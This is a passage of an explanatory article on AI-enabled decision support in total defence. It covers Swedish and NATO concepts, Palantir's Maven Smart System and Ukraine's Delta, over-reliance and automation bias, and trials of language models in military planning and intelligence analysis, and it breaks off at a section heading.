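# AI-enabled decision support in total defence: civil and military use, work with allies and over-reliance

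## What are total defence and AI-enabled decision support?

Total defence is a country's combined military and civil activity to prepare for and withstand crisis and war. It involves the armed forces, ministries, municipalities, hospitals, power companies, hauliers, voluntary organisations and residents. AI-enabled decision support is software that uses artificial intelligence to sort information, make predictions or recommend actions, while a person makes the decision. Military headquarters and civil agencies both use such software, and their decisions often depend on each other. For example, the route of an allied convoy affects which roads an ambulance service can rely on.

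### The Swedish model and its relatives

Under Swedish law, total defence is the activity needed to prepare Sweden for war. It has a military half and a civil half, called civil defence, which involves protecting people, keeping vital services running and supporting the armed forces. The Government of Sweden's *Development of modern total defence* (2018) explains that when the government declares the highest state of alert, total defence widens to cover all the activities of society. The authorities can then call on every resident aged 16 to 70, whatever their citizenship, according to *Heightened state of alert* by the Swedish Civil Defence and Resilience Agency (MCF), which coordinates civil defence nationally and was called the Swedish Civil Contingencies Agency (MSB) until January 2026.

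Sweden let most of this lapse after the Cold War. According to the Government of Sweden (2017), most planning for war ended at the beginning of this century, and the country dismantled large parts of the old system, particularly on the civil side. On 10 December 2015 the government ordered the armed forces and MSB to start planning again. The order, *Uppdrag till Försvarsmakten och MSB avseende totalförsvarsplanering* (2015), stated that much of the old legislation was still in force. But Sweden lacked practice. Eight years later the Swedish Defence Commission (2023), which includes members of parliament from several parties, judged that civil defence was still building up from a low level and that decision-makers were not used to starting from the demands of war.

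The current planning figures come from *The Strategic Environment and Planning Assumptions for Swedish Total Defence, 2025–2030* (2026), by the Swedish Armed Forces and MCF. Total defence must cope with a major war in Europe for at least three months. In the first phase, civil organisations must manage largely on their own resources for at least two weeks. The planners also expect confirmed information to be hard to obtain and share. MCF has a mandate to lead and coordinate the civil half of total defence, but not to command it. Each municipality, agency and company remains responsible for its own preparations, so a decision-support tool for total defence would have many owners and users.

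Other countries define total defence differently. *Styrker og svakheter ved dagens totalforsvar* (Sellevåg, Birkemo and colleagues, 2022), a study for a Norwegian government commission, uses Norway's official concept of mutual support between the armed forces and civil society, from peace to armed conflict. The concept therefore covers military help to the police after a terrorist attack as well as civil help to the army. Finland uses the term comprehensive security, meaning that authorities, businesses, organisations and citizens jointly secure society's vital functions. It kept conscription and emergency stockpiles through the decades when Sweden was winding down its own preparations. Singapore launched its Total Defence in 1984 and divides it into pillars: military, civil, economic, social, psychological and, since 2019, digital.

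### Article 3 and host-nation support

When Sweden joined NATO in March 2024, its total defence became tied to two articles of the North Atlantic Treaty. Article 5 is the promise of mutual defence, and Article 3 commits the allies to "maintain and develop their individual and collective capacity to resist armed attack". Help under Article 5 requires political decisions and then the movement of forces, so Swedish planners assume that Sweden will face the initial attack with its own means, using the individual capacity described in Article 3.

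NATO's *Resilience, civil preparedness and Article 3* divides the civil side of that duty into continuity of government, continuity of essential services, and civil support to military operations. Since 2016, allies have been able to measure themselves against seven baseline requirements, which cover government, energy, uncontrolled movements of people, food and water, mass casualties, communications, and transport.

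Host-nation support is the civil and military help that a country gives allied forces on its territory. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Host-Nation Support (AJP-4.3)* (2021) covers peace, crisis and war, and includes forces that are only passing through. In Sweden, this support means bases for allied air and naval forces, along with transport, food, fuel, healthcare, electricity and communications. Reinforcements for Finland and the Baltic states would mostly cross Swedish land or waters, while refugees and casualties might be moving the other way. The armed forces have overall responsibility but cannot deliver the support alone. NATO estimates that on average about 75 per cent of host-nation support to its operations comes from local commercial infrastructure and services, and that civilian assets provide around 90 per cent of military transport in large operations. These round figures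 will vary by country. A staff officer planning an allied transit needs to know about port cranes, fuel stocks and drivers' shifts, and companies and municipalities hold most of that information.

### What counts as a decision-support system

*Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes decision-support systems as computerised tools that help people decide by displaying, synthesising or analysing information, or by proposing ways to reach a goal. The ICRC says these tools often influence decisions significantly but do not "make" them. An AI decision-support system uses AI, increasingly machine learning, for these tasks.

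In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) found no single clean definition of AI-enabled decision support in the literature, so they settled on six functions: taking in data, generating insights for each user, letting users build their own displays, automating steps that carry out a decision, sharing a common body of knowledge, and connecting directly to other systems. Automating the steps that carry out a decision stretches the meaning of "support". For example, once a human approves, the American version of the Maven Smart System, command software that NATO also uses, automatically sends target data and fire orders to artillery units. A person still decides, but one approval now sets off work that used to pass through several people, any of whom might have caught a mistake.

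It helps to sort the tools by what they put out.

Detection and data fusion show what is currently there and where it is. In military use, a display can show an air-defence operator the airborne objects that might be a threat, along with the units able to intercept them. In civil use, fire services in California have software that scans camera feeds for smoke. Fused data can feed a common operational picture, a shared and continuously updated display of who and what is where.

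Prediction and optimisation software produces forecasts and plans. It might estimate which artillery units will run out of ammunition first and suggest how to resupply them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compare this to the tools that parcel companies such as FedEx, UPS and Amazon already use to plan deliveries. How much a forecast can be trusted depends heavily on its subject. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human interaction, which lack accurate models and directly observed data. A forecast of an enemy's next move may still look as precise on a screen as a flood forecast.

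Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, produce text. Scale AI markets Donovan, a chatbot that government customers can adapt to classified data. A municipal crisis staff could use a similar model to condense a hundred incoming reports into one page. The text may describe, predict or recommend, so this category overlaps with the others, but it is listed separately because language models fail differently. CSET warns that they can present incorrect information confidently and fabricate justifications for it, whereas a detection system that misses a smoke plume gives no reasons for its error. Many products combine all these outputs in one interface.

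### One decision from start to finish

Ammunition resupply shows where AI enters a decision. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco go through the US Army's procedure step by step and propose a system to support it. Developers are working on parts of this system, but the complete system does not exist. The table arranges their account under six general steps.

| Step | What people do | Where AI could enter |
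|---|---|---|
| Collect | Units report stocks, consumption and expected needs for the next 24 to 72 hours | Merging the reports with planned targets, transport and road data |
| Interpret | Planners work out who will run short, and when | Forecasting demand |
| Propose options | Logistics staff draft an order and a distribution plan | Keeping a draft order up to date and comparing routes |
| Decide | A commander approves, changes or rejects the plan | Nowhere directly, though software has shaped what the commander sees |
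| Act | Depots, drivers and receiving units carry out the order | Formatting and sending messages after approval |
| Check | Staff compare deliveries with the next stock reports | Flagging gaps between plan and result |

The weak point is the stock reports at the start of the process. They have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, and staff now reconcile them by voice, email, chat and spreadsheet. Suppose a battery has 40 rounds left but its report lists 400. The forecast then shows no shortage, the draft order leaves the battery out, and the commander approves a plan that looks finished, even though the later steps added no errors of their own. A planner who phones the battery might find the mistake, but a faster process can remove the step in which that call would be made.

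It is also hard to establish afterwards how much the software contributed to a decision. An interviewee in Project Ploughshares' *Q&A* points out that these systems can support many steps of a military decision and that their exact role is not always easy to track. A commander may have chosen freely among good options or seen only the one that the software ranked first.

### Over-reliance and its opposite

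Over-reliance means depending on a tool more than its accuracy in the situation at hand warrants. For any single piece of advice there are four possible outcomes:

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct reliance | Under-reliance: good advice goes to waste |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance: the tool's error goes through | Correct rejection |

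Two error rates summarise the table over many decisions:

- Over-reliance rate = P(follow | advice wrong), the share of wrong advice that people follow.
- Under-reliance rate = P(reject | advice right), the share of right advice that people turn down.

The two rates need to be read together, because someone who follows every recommendation has an under-reliance rate of zero and an over-reliance rate of one, while someone who ignores the tool has the reverse. Following one wrong recommendation doesn't prove bad judgement, since a person with no better information may be sensible to follow a tool that is usually right. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how reliable the tool is in the case at hand. People with calibrated trust follow right advice much more often than wrong advice.

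How much each error costs depends on the tool's accuracy. Take a yes-or-no decision, where rejecting wrong advice leaves the right answer, and let *a* be the share of advice that is right. Then

share of wrong decisions = *a* × P(reject | advice right) + (1 − *a*) × P(follow | advice wrong).

In an invented example, a careful user catches half of the wrong advice but also rejects a tenth of the right advice. With a tool that is right 90 per cent of the time, this user gets 14 per cent of decisions wrong (0.09 + 0.05), while a colleague who always follows the advice gets 10 per cent wrong. If the tool's accuracy falls to 60 per cent, the careful user is wrong 26 per cent of the time and the colleague 40 per cent. Their error rates are equal at an accuracy of about 83 per cent. A habit of obedience that worked well in training can therefore become the worse policy once conditions change. CSET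 lists such changes among the main risks, noting that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. The calculation also gives all errors equal weight, although in a hospital evacuation or an air-defence engagement some errors clearly do more harm than others.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow wrong automated advice, or to miss what the automation failed to flag. Following wrong advice is an error of commission, such as sending trucks to a battery that has plenty of ammunition. An error of omission is a failure to act because the tool raised no alarm, as with the battery whose 40 rounds appeared as 400. Omissions are easy to miss when counting errors, because there is no recommendation to record as followed or rejected. They fit the table only if the absence of an alert counts as advice that nothing is wrong.

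The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject automated advice even when it is right. In experiments, which tendency prevails varies with the task and the users.

### Interoperability has three layers

Most decisions in total defence involve more than one organisation, and often more than one country. Interoperability is the ability of different organisations' systems, procedures and people to work together. NATO notes that it does not necessarily require common equipment, as long as the equipment can connect and exchange data. NATO Allied Command Transformation, the command responsible for developing the alliance's future capabilities, divides interoperability into three layers. The technical layer concerns whether systems can exchange data in real time, the procedural layer whether tactics, techniques and procedures match, and the human layer whether people share an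 operational language, trust one another and train together.

The command gives the example of a Norwegian radar, a German air-defence unit and a Dutch command post. Even if the radar track reaches the Dutch screen without a fault, the operation can stall if the German and Dutch rules differ on who may order an engagement. The same layers apply inside one country, between a county administrative board and a regional military staff. In the American case studies, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco concluded that access to data was a bigger obstacle than writing software. Part of the problem was technical, because much of the data sat in slides and unit-specific spreadsheets, but they also blamed bureaucratic hurdles to releasing it.

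At the human layer, AI makes it harder to judge how far to trust information from another nation's system. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Interoperability is the Human and Digital Foundation of NATO's Military Power* (2026) counts an operator's trust in such information among the signs of success. Operators can judge a radar track using long experience of how radars go wrong. They have little basis for judging a label such as "probable hostile" if it comes from software that another country trained on data they have never seen, and the label may arrive without any indication of how often it is wrong.

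## Which AI tools do military headquarters use?

In NATO's headquarters, the main system that could now put a label such as "probable hostile" on a screen is Maven Smart System NATO, made by the American company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, when drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. Project Maven's image-recognition programme still exists. The Maven Smart System began as a spin-off in 2021 and uses the older programme's detections as one of many feeds, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension*.

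Most public information about Maven Smart System covers the American version. The fullest account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. NATO's version has many of the same functions but may differ in some respects.

### From a drone video to an order

Suppose a drone films a missile launcher at the edge of a wood. The video enters Maven alongside satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. US Central Command's installation drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS, citing a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Many sources have their own formats, so Maven first has to convert the data, which is conventional software engineering. This step may account for much of the time saved. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, recalled that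 analysts used to spend about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it.

Maven then links the records in one data model, which its developers call an ontology. The model defines types of things, such as vehicles, units and airfields, and the relations between them. A drone image, an intercepted radio call and last week's report can then all be linked to the same launcher on the map. This too is ordinary database work, but it controls which data the AI can access. In AFCEA's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, the AI chief of NATO's Maven task force gives the example of a commercial image that a country has marked "not for targeting". A tag in the image's metadata keeps it out of the targeting workflow. This is a fixed rule, and it works only if someone has set the tag correctly.

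Detection is the step that clearly depends on machine learning. Computer-vision models search the video and draw a yellow box around whatever they classify as a possible target, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. The models' accuracy depends on the conditions. Bloomberg has reported an accuracy of about 60 per cent, falling below 30 per cent in bad weather, according to an article in Fria Tider, a partisan Swedish outlet (*Sverige smygköper Palantir-system som tros ligga bakom bombning av flickskola i Iran*). The article doesn't say what kind of object or image the figures refer to. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, provides firmer evidence that conditions affect accuracy. Soldiers there saw an algorithm get worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off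 when they noticed a loss of accuracy, an example of calibrated trust that depends on operators noticing the loss.

Before a detection could become a target in the corps' exercises, staff had to identify the object, fix its location, filter out anything that was not a lawful target and rank what remained. At this stage, Maven mostly provides workflow software, which passes the candidate target and the evidence for it from the intelligence analyst to the person choosing targets. In the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, the corps reports that it could complete the review of a sensitive target within two hours using these tools. Language models can also be used at this stage. A former technology chief of the Maven programme told Manson that they can process thousands of detections, find patterns over time and help analysts interpret an adversary's intent.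 Their readings of intent have the same weakness as other forecasts of human behaviour.

Maven's recommendation algorithm then proposes and ranks the aircraft, artillery or other units that could strike the launcher, and the user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. CSIS does not say whether the algorithm learned from data, but it wouldn't have to, because ordinary arithmetic can rank units on those measures if their positions and fuel states are up to date. A bad recommendation may therefore come from an old position report, just as a wrong stock count can make the ammunition forecast wrong.

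In the last step, the request goes up the chain of command for approval. Once someone with authority accepts it, the software passes on the order and later stores the damage assessment. In one exercise, the corps used its detection tool on training equipment in North Carolina and Nevada. It sent targets to the fire-control system of an artillery brigade in Nevada, which fired live rounds, and passed a track through an air operations centre to a B-52 bomber. Palantir says that its software does not make lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report relayed in tportal's *Pentagon prelomio*. However, a person can be responsible for approving a target without having examined the evidence closely.

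### Where the language models sit

Maven's language models run in a separate layer, Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. Users can ask questions in ordinary language, work with documents they have uploaded, or set up assistants with access to particular information and tools. Another function, Machine-Assisted Disclosure, tracks the rules for releasing intelligence to foreign partners, processes requests and sends out what can be released. It includes a policy library that runs on a language model. For a country expecting allied reinforcements, this function may matter more than faster targeting, because the country can't use a warning that nobody has cleared for release.

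CSIS takes these descriptions largely from unpublished Palantir documents, so they show what the company offers but not how much staff use it. CSIS also repeats an unnamed official's claim, reported by Manson, that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. It does not explain how anyone measured these gains, so the figures also call for caution. The American version has so far relied on Anthropic's Claude, the subject of a dispute with the Pentagon, while NATO's version supports models from the French company Mistral AI and from Meta.

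American headquarters are also extending Maven beyond targeting. In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems and is taking on logistics, readiness, supply chains and budgets. He adds that the war with Iran exposed the need for a better way to plan against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks. These uses are closer than targeting to the daily work of total defence, and they depend more on good inventory data than on image recognition.

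### How NATO introduced its version

NATO finalised the contract on 25 March 2025, six months after formally identifying the requirement, which Breaking Defense describes as fast by the alliance's standards. The customer was Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations from Supreme Headquarters Allied Powers Europe (SHAPE) in Belgium. The command first tried the software in an exercise that May.

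Wider training followed in August 2025 at the Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, Norway, which directs NATO's largest headquarters exercises. More than 100 people took part, the centre reported in *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025). General users took one course and developers another, since staff officers can build their own applications on the platform. The director of the Maven task force, the American colonel Arnel David, said the exercise Steadfast Duel 2025 would be the command's first real test of the software. The exercise trained all three of NATO's joint force commands (Brunssum, Naples and Norfolk) at the same time.

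By March 2026, Maven was running at SHAPE and at the command in Brunssum, the Netherlands, whose area includes the Baltic states. The Norfolk command, which covers the Nordic region, was due to receive it in April or May. In *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*, Rozouvan quotes Norfolk's deputy commander, Vice Admiral James Morley, as saying, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us."

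One well-documented use of the NATO version is designing exercises. *AI in Audacious Training* (2026), by NATO's Allied Command Transformation, describes a tool that drafts a storyline and incidents, which planners then edit. A second tool proposes moves for the opposing force as the exercise unfolds. Mistakes do little harm in this setting, because an implausible enemy move wastes some of the exercise staff's time and an experienced planner can delete it.

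On 22 June 2026, NATO Maven reached what NATO's Joint Warfare Centre calls "full technical operational capability" (*NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability*, 2026). Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* omits the word "technical", and Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, published on 30 November, reports only that the system achieved initial operating capability earlier in the year. The official wording is the narrowest description of a full capability and fits the evidence best.

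The declaration is based on a letter that the NATO Communications and Information Agency, which had acquired the software, sent on 26 June to SHAPE, which uses it. The agency wrote that the software met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements. Separately, NATO's Security Accreditation Board accepted the software's security and cleared it for the alliance's classified network, so headquarters may use it for real missions as well as exercises.

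They don't certify that its detections are accurate or that staff make better decisions with it. The announcement gives no figures on either point, and it describes installation across all the subordinate headquarters as still to come. In May 2026 the training centres were still drawing up a plan to compare AI-enabled exercise design with the existing method. The declaration also doesn't cover the connections to each member's national systems, where compliance with Federated Mission Networking (FMN), NATO's framework for linking national networks, is in dispute.

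Use has still grown. David told AFCEA that there were more than 10,000 users, and AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* reports that his team had integrated 15 systems in under a year. He told Forces News that generals and admirals support the change, while many officers of his own rank would rather keep using PowerPoint. He considers their thinking dangerous. Their reluctance may just be habit, but some caution is reasonable when users have never seen a tool's error rates.

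Besides Maven, NATO has new command-and-control software for land forces, called SitaWare Headquarters. Its supplier, Systematic, announced in June 2025 that the software had reached initial operational capability.

### Twenty people against two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven is that 20 people using it can do the work of 2,000. It comes from Probasco's study of the 18th Airborne Corps, which developed the software through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. She wrote that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its cell, had shown it could match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell in Operation Iraqi Freedom, the American-led war in Iraq that began in 2003. The earlier cell had more than 2,000 staff.

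The study doesn't define "performance", which could mean targets handled per hour, the time from detection to strike, or the share of strikes that hit the right target. A cell could do well on one and badly on another. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and observed one development exercise. They studied how the army had managed to build the software and deliberately left out operational details. The claim is therefore an informed judgement from a case study, unsupported by any published measurement.

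The settings also differed. Scarlet Dragon progressed from simulations to live fire at practice targets, with no enemy trying to hide, deceive or jam. The headcounts may not be comparable either. At least 21 companies helped build the system, and Palantir engineers worked beside the soldiers. The Kentucky National Guard describes a similar arrangement in Qatar, where an artillery team of five sat with a Maven field representative. If the 2,000 included support staff and the 20 did not, part of the hundredfold difference comes from who was counted.

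Later accounts apply the claim too broadly. 24 Канал's *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії*, relaying *The Times* in July 2026, extends it to NATO's version and to analytical work in general, neither of which was part of the original comparison.

Army leaders also hoped that firing units would one day make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting targets dismissed as well as targets chosen. If 20 people shared the work evenly and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision. An experienced analyst can reject an obvious false alarm in that time, but checking whether a building is still a barracks probably takes longer.

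### Delta, built during a war

Ukraine's Delta began as a shared battlefield map made by volunteers from Aerorozvidka, a group that flew reconnaissance drones after Russia's first invasion in 2014. The Ministry of Defence later took over its development. The government formally approved Delta for the armed forces in February 2023, after units had used it in full-scale war for about a year. It runs in the cloud and opens on a laptop, tablet or phone, so a drone crew and a brigade headquarters can work from the same map even if they belong to different services.

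Besides the map, Delta has modules for streaming drone video and planning drone flights, and a secure messenger. It uses machine learning mainly on the video, where the ministry's Avengers software picks out enemy vehicles. The map, the messenger and the flight planner work without AI. Much of Delta's value as a common operational picture therefore comes from getting reports into one place quickly.

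Maven has to connect systems that different organisations built separately, whereas Delta gives many units the tools they use to create the data. Delta therefore has fewer formats to convert, but a country at peace, with decades of older systems and separate budgets, would find this approach hard to copy. Delta has not replaced all foreign software in Ukraine, which also uses Maven, according to Calea Europeană's *Ar fi stupid să nu-l folosim*, which relays a report by Politico Europe.

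### What the Nordic and Baltic states have said

Forces News reports that all 32 NATO members have access to Maven, so officers from every Nordic and Baltic country can encounter it through the alliance. It is much less clear which AI tools their own armed forces use.

Sweden is the best-documented case, mostly because of a leak. In June 2026, Söderin's *Hemliga chattar*, published in the newspaper Dagens ETC, reported that Sweden had bought the Maven Smart System in early September 2025. The evidence was private chat messages from a man who had worked as Palantir's sales agent in Denmark. He was well placed to know, though a sales agent also has reasons to exaggerate a sale. Palantir's head in Sweden has confirmed that the company works with the armed forces and several other Swedish authorities, but Omni's *Uppgifter* noted at the time that neither the company nor the armed forces had confirmed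 that the product was Maven. The armed forces decline to release documents, citing operational secrecy, and the defence minister refers questions to them. Two days after the first article, the supreme commander avoided a reporter's questions on camera, according to *Här flyr ÖB frågor om avtalet med Palantir* (Burrows, 2026).

The Swedish Armed Forces were more open about their plans in 2022, when they wrote that the air force wanted a unit for AI-supported intelligence analysis, although they did not explain what it would do. The present secrecy is a particular problem for total defence because a county administrative board or a hospital may not know whether software helped produce a military warning. The "several other authorities" could include civil ones, but Palantir has not named them.

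Less public information is available about Denmark and Finland. Defence authorities in both countries use Palantir software, according to Fakti's *Poland signs $300 million deal with Palantir*, which adds that not every country on its list uses Maven. The Danish military was told to stop talks about buying Maven, according to VietNamNet's *Ba Lan đặt cược vào công nghệ AI chiến trường của Mỹ*, which cites the Danish outlet Altinget. Both reports can be true, since Palantir sells other products. A Finnish company has connected its technology to NATO's version of Maven, but that doesn't show what Finnish headquarters use.

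Norway, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are not on the list of countries whose defence authorities use Palantir software. The Joint Warfare Centre in Norway uses Maven, but the centre belongs to NATO, so this is not evidence that Norway has bought the system. All four countries may also use AI tools from other suppliers or have built their own.

Poland, their neighbour on the Baltic Sea, has disclosed far more. On 27 November 2026 it signed a five-year contract for Maven worth about $300 million, after tests and exercises with Palantir's engineers. The defence ministry says the data will stay within closed military infrastructure and Palantir will have neither the encryption keys nor remote access. Poland is also developing two systems of its own, AIRON and NEFRYT, which could eventually replace the American software. The defence minister has talked of sharing Poland's experience with the Baltic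 and Scandinavian allies.

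## Do the tools improve military planning and analysis?

Most evidence on whether AI helps military staff make better decisions comes from small trials of tools other than Maven. These trials mainly tested language models, often with officers still in training. Participants usually report that the software speeds up searching and drafting. There is much less evidence that it improves the plans, partly because few organisers graded them.

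### Swedish and Norwegian planning exercises

The Swedish Armed Forces commissioned the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) to develop a language model for military use, according to the trade publication Nordic Defence Sector. The tool follows a Swedish method for planning under time pressure (*planering under tidspress*). In two studies, 71 people tried it, first at the specialist officer training programme in Halmstad and then on the Army Tactical Course in Skövde. The researchers used surveys, observation and focus groups.

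Participants found the tool most useful for quickly searching and summarising orders, manuals and regulations, and several used it as a sounding board. They had trouble writing effective instructions for it, and many felt that checking its answers took too long. It was also poor at analysing maps and images, a serious gap because much in tactical planning depends on details such as which bridge can carry a tank and which ridge hides a battery. FOI's Zackarias Alenljung argues that future tools need to be part of a digital command system that receives data from battlefield sensors.

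*Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning* (Schroder, Raskin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with a different product. The researchers adapted Palantir's AI platform to propose battalion plans and tested it on scenarios written by senior military professionals. Its output was inconsistent, and its most notable weakness was that it integrated graphics poorly. Map reading may improve as the models do, but the time needed for checking may be harder to reduce because it also depends on what the reader already knows.

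FOI concluded that language models can already support tactical planning, particularly at higher command levels, where there is more text to process. It also warned about confidentiality, since the studies used commercial models. The methods were good for finding out what officers liked and disliked, but can't show whether the plans improved. A summary that omits an important restriction can read as smoothly as a complete one, so a satisfied user may not know that anything is missing.

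Sweden and Norway ran a joint experiment in June 2025 during Comprehensive Shield, a three-week staff exercise for master's students at the Norwegian Defence University College. Three teams planned for the same scenario. One used NATO's planning method without AI, another used the same method with AI, and the third used AI with a combination of systems thinking and design methodology. Swedish Defence University's *AI tested in military operational planning exercise* reports benefits such as more creativity, better decision support and less mental workload. The team using NATO's method with AI relied on the tool throughout and felt it gradually deepened their understanding of the problem. The design team used the tool less, mainly because its format didn't suit their way of working.

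The fairest comparison is between the two teams that used NATO's method, because only the AI support was meant to differ. But each condition had only one team, so a single strong planner could account for the difference. The design team changed both method and tool, so its experience is better evidence of whether the tool fits a method than of the effect of AI. The university describes how participants experienced the planning but gives no grades for the plans.

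### Intelligence analysis against the clock

*The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) reports a German experiment with a stronger design, which assigned participants at random and judged their answers against a standard. The participants were 30 soldiers from a master's programme in intelligence. After one exclusion, 14 worked with an AI tool and 15 without it. One of the four authors works at the German AI company Aleph Alpha, though the paper declares no conflict of interest.

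Both groups received the same 50 news articles about Syria and had 30 minutes to brief a commander on the 2017 sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun. About a third of the articles were directly useful, another third mentioned the attack in passing, and the rest contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas" but were unrelated to it. The AI group could ask questions in ordinary German, read automatic summaries, and see names and places highlighted. The other group had a keyword search and the opening words of each paragraph.

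The researchers scored the answers against those of seven experienced analysts, who had no AI and no time limit. The AI group scored over 6.5 points higher on average, and its probability estimates were closer to the analysts'. The advantage came from questions with largely factual answers, such as who controlled an area or what weapons the Americans used. The researchers found no significant difference on questions that required a longer argument.

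The AI search gave wrong answers to two trick questions because it always finds a passage that could fit the question. One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike, when none had. A planner who asks which other convoys will use a road tonight could likewise get a wrong answer if there are none.

In the experiment by Nitzl and colleagues, the group using AI produced more correct answers in 30 minutes than the group without it, which is a useful result. The paper also suggests that AI saves time, partly because the experts took an average of 3 hours 49 minutes. That comparison isn't valid, because the researchers stopped both groups at 30 minutes. The experiment covered one scenario with text sources only, and the participants were students. Its scoring also couldn't reward an answer that was better than the experts' own.

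### Three orders at Fort Polk

The most realistic account comes from the 3rd Brigade of the US 101st Airborne Division, which used AI tools during an exercise at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Three captains on its staff described the exercise for the Modern War Institute at West Point. The brigade produced three complete operations orders in about 23 hours each, fast enough to meet the army's rule that a headquarters should leave two-thirds of the planning time to its subordinate units.

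The captains consider turning a spoken plan into a draft order the most important use. A planning officer stood at the map and talked through a defensive operation for 20 minutes, while intelligence and fire-support officers added details. Software transcribed the talk, and an AI tool turned the transcript into a draft order in the army's format. The draft was ready 30 minutes later. Another tool had picked out tasks, limits and deadlines from the division's order, so the brigade could send its battalions a first warning within an hour.

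The staff worked out the possible courses of action by hand, with the commander, and used AI tools to write up the result. The captains argue that this gave the commander and staff more time to think. That seems plausible, but they don't measure what anyone did with the time. They also say that the pace was faster than most brigades manage at the centre, but they give no comparison group or figures for the same staff working without AI.

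The captains' list of errors is more informative. It includes wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines (the lines on a map that coordinate an advance), invented names for control measures, and travel times that were wrong by 30 to 60 minutes. The section chiefs caught these mistakes, and the captains credit their training and discipline. The list includes only errors that somebody noticed, so it doesn't show how many got through. The network was also unclassified and working normally, with no enemy trying to disrupt it.

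### Faster plans and better plans

Speed is easy to measure and useful for publicity. A model for predicting radar coverage, developed by a Swedish Defence University researcher and a colleague at Saab, takes seven minutes, compared with nine hours for more traditional models, according to Swedish Defence University (2023). The American company Scale AI advertises a 36 per cent cut in planning time in *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. Neither figure measures the quality of the resulting decisions.

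The US Air Force has tested the speed and quality of AI planning tools in a series of experiments called DASH. In the second experiment, staff working by hand produced three attack plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, or about 400 times as many plans per minute, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). But some of the AI plans were not viable, and their faults were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. Major General Robert Claude blamed the fact that developers had two weeks to build the tools. Only someone who knows sensors well would catch such a fault, and the eight seconds do not include the time needed for that check.

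AI did much better in the third experiment, in September 2025. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools produced options in under a minute, while American, Canadian and British personnel took about 19 minutes. The Air Force considered 97 per cent of the best tool's options viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the human options.

These percentages compare the best of several tools with human performance in general. The comparison would be fairer if it used the average tool, or if the Air Force had chosen the best tool in one round and tested it in another. The experiment's leader, Colonel John Ohlund, gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems and put them under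 stress. The participants had to remember about 20 pages of background, including data on missiles and jammers, and forgot some of it. The company behind the best tool had converted all of this material into a form its software could use. Generating options is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan, and Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

Language models do less well when the problem itself is unclear. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero et al., 2026) tested 20 recent models on mission analysis, the stage at which a staff defines its tasks, limits, assumptions and risks before proposing a plan. Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents. The documents included unconfirmed reports and conflicting figures. The experts also wrote 1,257 requirements for checking the models' briefs, and the best model met 62 per cent of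 them.

The models did worse the more they had to infer. They met 58 per cent of requirements when one document stated the answer, 49 per cent when they had to combine several facts, and 33 per cent when they had to make a judgement that appeared in no document. Similarly, AI helped most on factual questions in the German experiment. When the models failed to include something required, they left it out completely about 60 per cent of the time. These omissions are hard to spot because there is no false sentence for a reader to question.

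The benchmark has no human baseline, so 62 per cent may be better or worse than a real staff would achieve. A language model did the grading, though its verdicts agreed reasonably well with those of four trained planners. The planners split two against two on 26 of 190 verdicts. Plan quality is difficult to measure in any trial because experts can disagree on whether the same brief meets a written requirement. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, the company that advertises the 36 per cent time saving, but their findings make its sales claim look less impressive.

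None of these trials tested a plan in a battle against an enemy who was trying to defeat it. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, still describe the effect of language models on human thinking and decisions as "unexplored", despite several years of US Army experiments. The German and Air Force results show that this is slightly too strong for narrow tasks, but it is fair for command decisions.

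### When checking cancels the time saved

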